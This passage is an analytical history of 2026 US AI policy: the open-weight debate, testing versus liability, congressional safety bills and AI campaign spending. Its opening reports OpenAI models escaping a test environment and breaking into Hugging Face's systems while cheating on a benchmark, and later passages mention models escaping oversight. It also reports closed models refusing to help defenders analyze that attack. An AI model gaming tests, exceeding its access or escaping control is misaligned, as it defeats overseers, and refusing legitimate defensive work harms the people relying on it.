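They acknowledged that a developer loses control of an open-weight model on release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that closed models can also be breached or fail without outsiders noticing, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. An incident that month supports these arguments. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack, commercial closed models refused to help on security grounds, so it used open models on its own computers, according to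 Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

The refusals show that safeguards can hinder defenders during an emergency. A closed developer could solve this by giving verified defenders a less restricted version, but it would have to approve them before the attack. The incident is weaker evidence about whether open release helps defenders more than attackers overall, because it involved only one victim and the attacking models were not open-weight copies run by a criminal.

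### Why OpenAI and Google signed and Anthropic did not

OpenAI and Google signed the letter within days of the first signatories. Microsoft's web page *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 270 signatories as of August 3, including Amazon and SpaceX.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, explained that the company had "long benefited from open source" and pointed to Gemma, its family of open-weight models (Benzinga, 2026). OpenAI's reasons are less clear. The day before the letter came out, its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing". Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suspected that OpenAI was worried about the government deciding which models companies could offer. OpenAI had just been through that with GPT-5.6. It also had its own open models to protect, released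 in August 2025 after Altman said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness (Fortune, 2025).

The late signatures may also have been partly about appearances. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would all gain if Washington blocked Moonshot's models. Signing was an easy way for OpenAI and Google to show that they were not asking for a block, and they could still keep their own testing plans.

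Anthropic was the only leading developer that refused to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In a post Anthropic published on July 27, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous abilities "a public good" and argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, whether open or closed.

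He agreed with much of the letter but rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His counterexample was biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defense would take years even in the best case. He wanted tests to settle such questions.

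Anthropic sells only closed models, so it would benefit from a test that open competitors could not pass. The signatories had interests too, since Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run their own models, and businesses that build on AI want cheaper models. Both sides' claims about attackers and defenders therefore need independent evidence.

### One pass mark for open and closed models

Users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so a good result on a pass-or-fail test with the safeguards on is weak evidence of what the model could do for an attacker who removes them. The signatories did not discuss this problem.

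Suppose testers measure how often a model completes a dangerous biology task, and the law allows a success rate of up to 5%:

| What the testers examine | Success rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model behind the developer's filters | 1% | Pass |
| A downloadable copy with its safeguards intact | 2% | Pass |
| The same copy after someone removes the safeguards | 60% | Fail |

The second result is misleading, because an attacker would use the version in the third row. Testing every model without safeguards would fix that, but the closed model would then fail too, even if its filters work well. If legislators raised the limit to 60% to let the closed model pass, the open copy would also pass.

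The most accurate solution is to test each model in the form an attacker could realistically get. Testers would examine a closed model with its safeguards on and also check how hard it is to bypass them or steal the model. They would examine an open model with its safeguards removed and after some further training for harmful tasks. The pass mark would be the same for both, but in practice a developer could release some models only in closed form. Open developers could fairly call this a ban on their most capable models, but it would be based on what those models can do, and a developer could avoid it by making the model safer.

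Developers don't yet have a reliable way to do that. Amodei mentioned research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on "modular" training. If a developer could confine dangerous knowledge to one part of a model and leave that part out of the public version, removing the safeguards would not restore the knowledge. This approach seems more promising for biology than for hacking, because a model that can find software flaws to repair them can also find them for an attacker.

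Legislators could also exempt models below the frontier, as both Amodei and Hassabis suggested. Most open models from startups and universities would then need no test. If the law defines the frontier as the current best models, a model too dangerous to publish in 2026 could become exempt in 2027 while remaining just as dangerous. If the law sets a fixed level of ability, more open models will cross it every year, and small developers will eventually need tests too. A fixed level is better for biological weapons. For hacking, delaying a model's release could be enough if defenders use the time to repair their systems.

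Neither solution deals with foreign developers. Amodei wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese government would need to take part. He thought limited cooperation on biological weapons might be possible because preventing their spread is in China's interest too. Without China's participation, people could still download untested Chinese models, as with SB 1047. In a related criticism of Anthropic's position, the law firm Mishcon de Reya found the company's cybersecurity concerns credible but thought that restricting access might favor large companies and would not stop sophisticated actors.

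A regulator could respond by testing only for added danger, approving an open American model if it was no more dangerous than what anyone could already download. But the least careful developer in the world would then in effect set the American standard.

### Sacks proposes liability instead

In September David Sacks, who had left his White House AI post in March but still chaired the president's council of science advisers, argued against any approval process. Anthropic and OpenAI had been discussing a slower pace of development, and Sacks told them to go ahead and slow down without asking the government for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He accused companies of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel", and objected to replacing product liability with an approval process. He thought liability and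 market pressure already disciplined developers.

Liability has advantages over a test. It covers harms that nobody thought to test for. Injured people can use a lawsuit to obtain a company's internal documents, while the results of a government test may stay secret. A developer also can't avoid liability by training a model to do well on a particular test.

Sacks was right to worry that approval could weaken liability. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that federal approval of a medical device blocks many state lawsuits over its safety, and an AI law could have the same effect. But Congress can write a testing law that preserves the right to sue, as Anthropic had proposed.

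Liability is a weak deterrent when the damage could exceed a company's assets. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the developer can pay at most $20 billion, so its own expected loss is only $200 million. Spending $1 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk would lose the developer money, even though society would gain $4 billion. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May, so the largest developers could pay much more than this one. But they could not raise close to their market value in cash after a disaster, and no payment could compensate the people killed.

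Compulsory insurance would help with smaller disasters, but insurers could not cover a $500 billion loss either. They would probably also want to test a model before setting a premium, which would bring back testing in private form.

It is also difficult to prove which model contributed to an attack. Suppose investigators know that an attacker used one of four models, each equally likely. The chance that any given model was involved is 25%, but a plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant was more likely than not responsible. The victims could therefore lose all four cases even though one of the models helped to cause the attack. A closed developer may have records of what the attacker asked, but an open-weight developer has none because the attacker ran the model on another computer. The attacker may also have modified the model first. Liability is therefore weakest for the open models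 that Sacks has publicly championed.

Constantin compared his position with Europe's, where new rules treating software as a product under strict liability apply from December 9, 2026. Under strict liability, claimants don't have to prove carelessness, but they must still prove that the product caused the harm. Europe is a precedent for rejecting approval of every model, but not for relying on liability alone, because it also has the AI Act.

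### Quieter about Trump than about Biden

Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump in July 2024 partly because of AI policy, and they welcomed his promise to repeal Biden's executive order. That order had required only reports, but in June 2026 Trump's officials held back models made by Anthropic and OpenAI.

Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, accused the two investors of having cared about access all along. His *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) quotes their 2024 podcast, in which Horowitz complained that they had "attempted and failed" to meet Biden, and both men talked warmly about dinner with Trump. A former colleague from the firm also worked in the Trump White House, and McCune praised that colleague, Sacks and Kratsios in the 2026 podcast. The praise appears to predate the June restrictions, so it is not evidence that the firm approved of them.

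The firm does not appear to have answered Masnick publicly. Horowitz said in 2024 that the government should regulate "when things start happening that do need regulation", and he could argue that Mythos met this condition while nothing in 2023 did. The firm could also note that the June restrictions applied to two of the largest developers and not to Little Tech. Neither argument fully explains the silence, because officials acting without published standards can restrict a startup just as easily, and the firm had warned for years about government control over releases.

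The open-weights letter is evidence against the broadest form of the charge. Andreessen Horowitz signed it less than a month after Masnick's article, while Trump's officials were considering action against Chinese open models, so the firm was willing to oppose the administration at least indirectly. But the letter does not criticize any official or mention the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI. The firm objected when the administration threatened models that its startups use, which fits concern for its investments better than loyalty to Trump or a consistent objection to government vetoes.

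## June to December 2026: how each group answered the bills in Congress

On June 4, 2026, two days after President Trump signed his order on voluntary testing, six House members published a draft bill that would require outside audits of frontier developers. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the group. Few of the organizations that responded objected to the audits themselves. They argued about which state laws Congress would override in exchange, who would choose the auditors and who could stop a dangerous model.

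### The Great American AI Act

The 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, would cover developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They would have to publish a safety plan and hire a CAISI-licensed private auditor to check their compliance twice a year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Violations could cost $1 million a day. The draft would also authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its budget and more than the Institute for Progress's minimum.

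In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use them. Trahan's office wrote that the bill would leave the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois "federalized". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that Illinois's law would survive. But DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said the draft could override all three states' laws, which better fits the description from Trahan's office.

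Safety groups liked the draft's audits but opposed its preemption of state laws. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to loss of control and defended its outside auditors, but he wanted states to keep their powers.

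Other critics were harsher. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large tech companies, said the draft traded away child-safety and civil-rights laws "for nothing in return". The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and the Association of Flight Attendants gave it a "hard no" and called it a giveaway to the industry at workers' expense. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, warned that the rules would be "just words on paper" without federal employees to enforce them. A House Democratic commission rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Some on the right also opposed preemption, including the Texas Republican Chip Roy, who called it a "non-starter".

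Patrick Hedger, policy director of NetChoice, an association of internet companies, supported the effort in general but thought the "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets.

Haworth overstated her case, because the draft let states keep enforcing civil-rights, labor and privacy laws and made audits compulsory. Carson's objection is stronger. If a new danger appeared during the three years, no state could respond with a rule on how companies build models. CAISI's authority would also expire after three years, so the federal audits could lapse just as the states regained their powers.

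Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal think tank, thought the draft was worth fixing. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but "net-negative as written" because of preemption.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It dropped the draft's sections on education and the workforce and narrowed its preemption of state laws. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the bill would override new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but would generally leave regulation of AI use to the states. The bill would also let the Commerce Department suspend a model's development or deployment in an emergency.

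The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has two tiers of duties. A developer enters the lower tier if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, earned more than $50 million over three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI in that time. Developers in this tier would have to publish a safety plan and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they followed it. In the upper tier, which starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a licensed evaluator would also judge whether the plan was good enough.

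Both tiers of the FRONTIER Act require revenue as well as spending, so a laboratory that spent $10 billion trying to build superintelligence but sold nothing would fall under neither. Anthropic's June framework would have covered that laboratory, because heavy research spending alone was enough. The Commerce Department could raise the Act's thresholds but not lower them, so it could not extend the Act to a dangerous model that was cheap to train.

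The bill's definition of adequate safety is also permissive, because precautions count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The expected loss would be $50 billion, so an evaluator could judge its precautions adequate. Any rule that permits new models has to tolerate some risk, but this one sets no upper limit on that risk, and the victims of a disaster might not be the people who benefited.

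Several critics of the June draft welcomed the FRONTIER Act. Within a week, Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he said it still had flaws. *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, quotes him alongside Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the safety group Encode, who found the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, a safeguard Fatima Faisal Khan had also found missing from OpenAI's blueprint.

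Supporters on the right emphasized how few companies the bill would affect. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised it for focusing on a handful of developers and leaving everyone else alone. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, said it would let smaller innovators spend their time building technology, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Investors had made a similar argument for Little Tech, but these supporters used it to back compulsory audits.

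| Organization | Type | Bill | Position | Main change wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | Safety | June draft | Opposed | No preemption |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Safety | June draft | Liked the audits, opposed preemption | No preemption |
| LawAI | Legal think tank | June draft, then FRONTIER Act | Critical, then strongly supportive | Narrower preemption in June |
| Encode | Safety | FRONTIER Act | Supportive | Further fixes, not specified |
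| AVERI | Auditing research | FRONTIER Act | Supportive | Keep state laws until federal rules are ready |
| Tech Oversight Project | Tech accountability | June draft | Opposed | No preemption |
| Public Citizen | Consumer | June draft | Critical | Federal staff to enforce it |
| Teachers' and flight attendants' unions | Labor | June draft | Opposed | No override of state laws |
| NetChoice | Trade association | June draft | Supportive overall | Lighter audits and less data sharing |
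| Foundation for American Innovation | Center-right think tank | FRONTIER Act | Supportive | None stated |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Conservative advocacy | FRONTIER Act | Supportive | None stated |

Trahan's office chose most of the statements on the FRONTIER Act, so they include no opponents. The table also lists no developers, investors or civil-rights groups, but they may still have responded to the bill, since companies in particular often lobby in private. OpenAI came close to a public position in September, when it asked Congress for mandatory safety rules, but it did not commit to this bill.

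### The letter of September 16

By September the Senate was drafting its own legislation. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were also pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

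On September 16, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they made three demands, which they called the minimum for a federal law:

- The government, and not AI companies, should set mandatory and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent evaluators should examine advanced models and the way companies develop them, and no company should be able to opt out.
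- Federal law should be a floor, so that states could add stricter rules.

The signatories wanted more examination of models before companies used them internally or released them. They cited the summer's incidents, in which models had escaped human oversight, and accused companies of not being fully open about them. The letter left open whether officials should be able to block a model. Legislators could enforce a binding standard with a veto or with fines after release.

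Consumer and accountability groups made up a large part of the coalition, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Public Knowledge, Common Sense Media, Common Cause, Issue One, Demand Progress Action and the Tech Oversight Project. Safety groups also signed, including ARI, Encode, the Future of Life Institute, the Secure AI Project and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, as did the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, signed as an individual, so people with different final goals could support the same demands.

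None of the main civil-rights organizations signed. The Leadership Conference, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the ACLU, the NAACP, Color Of Change and the National Fair Housing Alliance are missing from the list. No labor union signed either. The organizers may not have asked them, so their absence is weak evidence of disagreement. Public Citizen did sign, and it had also signed the 2024 letter to the Commerce Department about algorithmic harms, which makes it the clearest link between the two camps.

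The demands would have given civil-rights groups little reason to sign. The signatories wrote about "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" and did not mention discrimination, housing, hiring or policing. They mentioned present harms only briefly, when they complained about products that endanger users and remarked that child safety rules for chatbots also deserve attention. A company could meet all the testing demands without checking whether its model treats job applicants fairly, the omission civil-rights groups had complained about since 2023.

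Preserving state powers would help civil-rights groups more. Whatever Congress decided about frontier models, states could still require accuracy tests for facial recognition or prohibit biased hiring software. This may be the best basis for cooperation between civil-rights groups and safety advocates, because they would not have to agree on which risks matter most.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would require outside evaluators to assess frontier developers for catastrophic risk. But the evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department and could certify their own competence. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), a developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend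 on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

The draft differed from the framework Anthropic had published in June on the three most disputed subjects:

| Subject | Framework, June | Draft bill, October |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Using an unqualified or conflicted evaluator is a violation; the government might rate and assign evaluators | Evaluators register and certify themselves |
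| Blocking a model | An agency could act on four kinds of violation, including a finding of significant catastrophic risk; requiring a lawsuit is optional | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court that a catastrophe is foreseeable and imminent |
| State laws | Stay in force unless federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's proposals | Congress overrides those on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports |

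The draft required a risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures, so the October test is hard to meet for reasons other than the size of the catastrophe. In June, Anthropic had listed a court order as an option for legislators, so requiring one is not a complete reversal.

The requirement that the danger be imminent matters more. Suppose testers find that a model could guide a trained biologist through making a pathogen, which would take eight months of laboratory work. The danger is foreseeable on the day of release, but the developer's lawyers could argue that it is not imminent until somebody starts work. If the model has open weights, it would be too late by then to recall it.

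The clearest reversal was on state laws. The October draft would have overridden several of them while leaving out the evaluator safeguards from June.

### The safety groups' criticism

Hashim called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Bullock predicted that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the "least bothersome" inspections at the lowest price. Developers could also pay auditors under the FRONTIER Act, but a licensed evaluator would have to show that it was independent of the industry. It could also lose its license if it approved a model that turned out to be inadequately protected. That would give it a reason to be strict, although the penalty would come only after a failure was discovered.

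Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry". The draft directed the court to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but not how the public would suffer if the model stayed available. Anthropic could answer that the government would already have proved that harm to bring the case. But a judge weighing a definite commercial loss against an uncertain disaster might treat the omission as deliberate. Calvin also thought the draft would make it harder to restrict a model than it is under existing law, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending one over catastrophic risks.

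Nat Purser of AVERI criticized the draft as too rigid. Under it, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Amodei had made a similar argument against rigid laws in June, but his company's bill applied that argument only to developers' obligations.

After the June export directive and its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic had good reason to fear that officials would act arbitrarily. The draft would have barred every agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model, and would have required Commerce to prove its case to a judge. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, concluded that Anthropic worried more about rules aimed at itself than about whether the government could enforce rules on everyone.

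Both dangers are real, and one law could address both, for example by letting officials order a 14-day pause that would end unless a court extended it. Officials could then act on the biologist's pathogen before release, and a hostile official could do only limited damage to a company he disliked. Hashim also credited the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, escaped models and automated research, so a combined bill might be stronger than either.

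*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described Anthropic as on the defensive. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, told critics that the language on preemption was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested later proposals would address some other complaints, but he did not promise licensing for evaluators or a looser test for blocking a model.

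### AI that builds AI

On October 26, ARI proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The plan would give the federal government more information about automated AI research while a task force under Jay Clayton was working out the government's relationship with developers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

A test of a finished model cannot provide this information. Suppose two companies release models with identical scores, but the first still relies on human researchers while AI does most of the research at the second. The first company's next model might arrive in eight months and the second's in two. Officials who saw only the test results would have no reason to watch the second company more closely.

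Disclosure also requires less of the government than a safety test does, since no one has to decide what score indicates too much danger. But companies would need to measure AI's contribution the same way. If one counted the share of code that AI wrote and another counted the share of experiments that AI designed, officials couldn't compare the figures. A report also wouldn't give anyone the power to slow a company down.

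A House bill with a similar aim, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can develop their successors without people, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted a ban instead. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. ControlAI and PauseAI US had already been campaigning for a ban on superintelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason objected to the bill in November, in an article headlined *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*.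 The bill also covers systems with certain "precursor" traits, so its reach depends heavily on how broadly officials would interpret that list. Casar later named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

### Stricter bills by December

Three testing bills were under discussion at the start of December. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and later released a draft. Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, also on November 19, Targeted News Service reported. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3.

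All three would leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues called a remarkable shift. Only five months earlier, safety groups had praised a bill that overrode some of those laws. Measured against the September letter's three demands, the bills compare as follows:

| Bill | Binding safety standards set by the government | Compulsory outside evaluation | States may go further |
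|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June | No | Yes, by licensed private auditors | Not on model development, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Partly, for safety plans and evaluators | Yes, with licensed evaluators for the largest developers | Not on audits, incident reports or risk disclosures |
| Anthropic's draft, October | No | Yes, by self-certified evaluators | Not on the same subjects |
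| FRONTIER Act, revised | No | Yes, by private organizations | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Yes, through approval of each advanced model | Yes, by private organizations | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Yes | Yes, by government evaluators | Yes |

The SAFE AI Act matches the letter most closely. Its evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use as well as before release, so they might catch a model that escaped during development. But working closely with the people they judge might make them reluctant to offend colleagues or future employers. Rotating them between companies would reduce that risk but sacrifice some expertise.

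*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) shows that the sponsors gave different reasons for the bill. Jacobs said that "no industry gets to police itself" and pointed to models that had broken out of test environments. Maloy, a Utah Republican, stressed clear rules, an outside check and her state's freedom to set its own safeguards. State powers had divided the parties' supporters in earlier debates, but here they helped bring a Republican and two Democrats together.

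The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve, or the resources it uses to develop them. A limit on resources such as computing power would be easier to enforce, because inspectors can count chips, while a limit on improvement requires a reliable measure of ability. David Sacks had accused companies that wanted to slow down together of trying to form a cartel. If CAISI set the limits, competitors would not need to agree among themselves, though the largest could still lobby for limits that suited them.

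Schiff's plan is the closest to what Altman asked for in 2023. In September, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation" and recommended independent monitors inside them. His bill goes further by requiring approval before a release. Andreessen Horowitz's warnings about licensing apply directly to the MONITOR Act, though they fitted SB 1047 badly.

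Industry and advocacy groups had barely had time to respond to the new texts, and Beyer was still asking experts for comments on his. The sponsors also lacked votes. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act had support from both parties, and only one Republican backed it. Obernolte, who had introduced the original FRONTIER Act, had not joined the revised version, though Trahan said they were still talking. The bills expire if Congress does not pass them by January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

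The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would take effect 18 months after enactment, which would be September 2028 if Congress passed it in March 2027. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI might be able to improve itself without human help during 2027. If that happens, the Act's limits on automated research would not yet be in force.

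## August 2025 to November 2026: campaign money and public opinion

While Congress argued over testing bills, AI investors and company staff spent heavily on congressional elections. Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but a donor can remain anonymous by giving to a nonprofit that then passes money to a super PAC.

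### Who paid for Leading the Future

Leading the Future started in August 2025 as a $100 million network that would support friendly candidates from both parties, according to Fortune (2025). Its super PACs include Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. In October 2026, a third, Building the Future, began running ads for supporters of data centers.

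Filings by Leading the Future, the lead committee, show that it had few donors. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed on January 30, listed $50.1 million in donations for 2025. On April 15, the committee reported another $25 million for the first quarter of 2026.

| Date | Donor | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 22, 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz's management company, credited equally to Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $25 million |
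| August 22, 2025 | The AI search company Perplexity | $100,000 |
| September 12, 2025 | Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | $12.5 million |
| September 12, 2025 | Anna Brockman, his wife | $12.5 million |
| February 11, 2026 | Andreessen Horowitz's management company, credited as before | $25 million |

The committee then reported no new donations for the third quarter (Hashim and Irwin, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, 2026).

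Leading the Future told NOTUS, a news site, that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found only $50.8 million in the network's filings for the same period. The other $74 million may have gone to nonprofits, such as the network's affiliate Build American AI, or included pledges. Pledges can fall through, as when Brockman told OpenAI staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million because the donations had become "so much of a distraction", according to Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026).

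The network wants a single national AI law that overrides state laws. It opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay" AI development, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026). It may not oppose every testing mandate, since a two-week test might not count as an undue delay. Its choice of candidates also leaves its position unclear. It spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, which Hashim and Irwin considered far from the network's original mission.

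### Who paid for Public First

Public First, the main network on the other side, wants stronger AI safeguards. Its parent nonprofit, Public First Action, said in June 2026 that it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Like its rival, Public First has one super PAC for Democrats, Jobs and Democracy, and one for Republicans, Defending Our Values.

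Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) said the nonprofit could use the money only for public education and policy work, not to influence any candidate's election. News reports that describe Public First's campaign ads as Anthropic-funded often leave out this restriction.

The restriction means that other people paid for the ads, and most of their names are secret. Figures from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and its page on *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) show that the two party super PACs had raised $29.2 million by September 30, about $23.3 million of it from the nonprofit, which doesn't have to name its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* had criticized this secrecy in the spring, when the untraceable amount was at least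 $5.5 million.

Anthropic's restriction also has less effect than it appears to. A nonprofit that had planned to spend $20 million of unrestricted money on policy work can use a restricted gift of the same size for that work and move the unrestricted money to elections. Anthropic's gift may therefore have increased campaign spending without paying for any ads.

Anthropic's staff could give to the super PACs directly. Dario Amodei gave $1 million on May 4, 2026, and five colleagues gave a combined total of about $2.2 million in June, according to Molly White's *Public First* page on Citation Needed. The page lists these gifts under Anthropic's name, but they were personal donations.

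Smaller groups attacked the industry's candidates. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), one of them, Guardrails Alliance, drew support from AI company employees and the American Federation of Teachers. Gage describes the group's main concern as who controls AI, which differs from the safety groups' fear of catastrophe.

Counts of total spending vary with the date and the groups included. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* puts the industry network's campaign spending at $37.6 million by early December. Gage counted $44.4 million for all the groups on the other side by November 6, so the network does not appear to have outspent its opponents. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) objects to both camps' money because a few companies and rich individuals are paying to choose the people who will regulate them.

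### Where companies and their executives disagreed

OpenAI does not appear among the donors in Leading the Future's January and April filings. But Brockman's September 2025 donation fitted the company's position at the time, since OpenAI was asking for voluntary testing and relief from state laws. That changed in June 2026, when OpenAI proposed putting New York's RAISE Act into federal law while the super PAC network was spending millions to keep Alex Bores, who co-wrote the Act, out of Congress.

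In September, OpenAI endorsed four California AI bills. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, called the company's state-by-state approach "reverse federalism". Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, contrasted this approach with the super PAC's campaign to override state laws. In October, Rozen pointed out that Brockman had signed the White House's voluntary safety agreement for OpenAI while the group he had funded was helping opponents of restrictions.

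OpenAI itself did not donate to the super PAC, but the two are not fully separate because Lehane had helped to found it, according to Hashim and Irwin. They attribute Brockman's decision not to give more to a backlash from OpenAI's staff. There is little separation between Andreessen Horowitz and the super PAC, since the firm's management company made both payments and the network's aims match the firm's.

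Anthropic and the network it supports also disagreed about preempting state laws. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who also leads Public First's Democratic super PAC, opposed preemption, but Anthropic's leaked October bill would have overridden several state laws.

### New York, South Carolina and Florida

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future's network spent $8.2 million against Bores, and Jobs and Democracy spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher.

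The industry network defeated Bores but gained little on policy, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The result is not good evidence of the power of safety money either, since Bores lost with nearly twice as much spent for him as against him. Bores and Lasher both supported AI safety, so the race shows almost nothing about whether voters wanted it.

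Both networks became more cautious after the primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had also preferred safe seats earlier in the year. In Texas, its Republican arm spent almost $1.3 million on two candidates who won their March primaries outright. Those wins suggested that the races had never been close, according to Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*.

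The network's largest expenditure in a competitive general election was $5.2 million, by Citation Needed's count, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. On the same day, voters around the country voted against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Voters can oppose a data center because of its noise or electricity use without having an opinion on testing AI models.

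In Florida's 25th District the networks supported opposing candidates. Defending Our Values spent $857,000 supporting the Republican Scott Singer and $740,000 against another Republican, Daniel Franzese. Singer lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom the industry network, Leading the Future, supported.

### What the races say about testing

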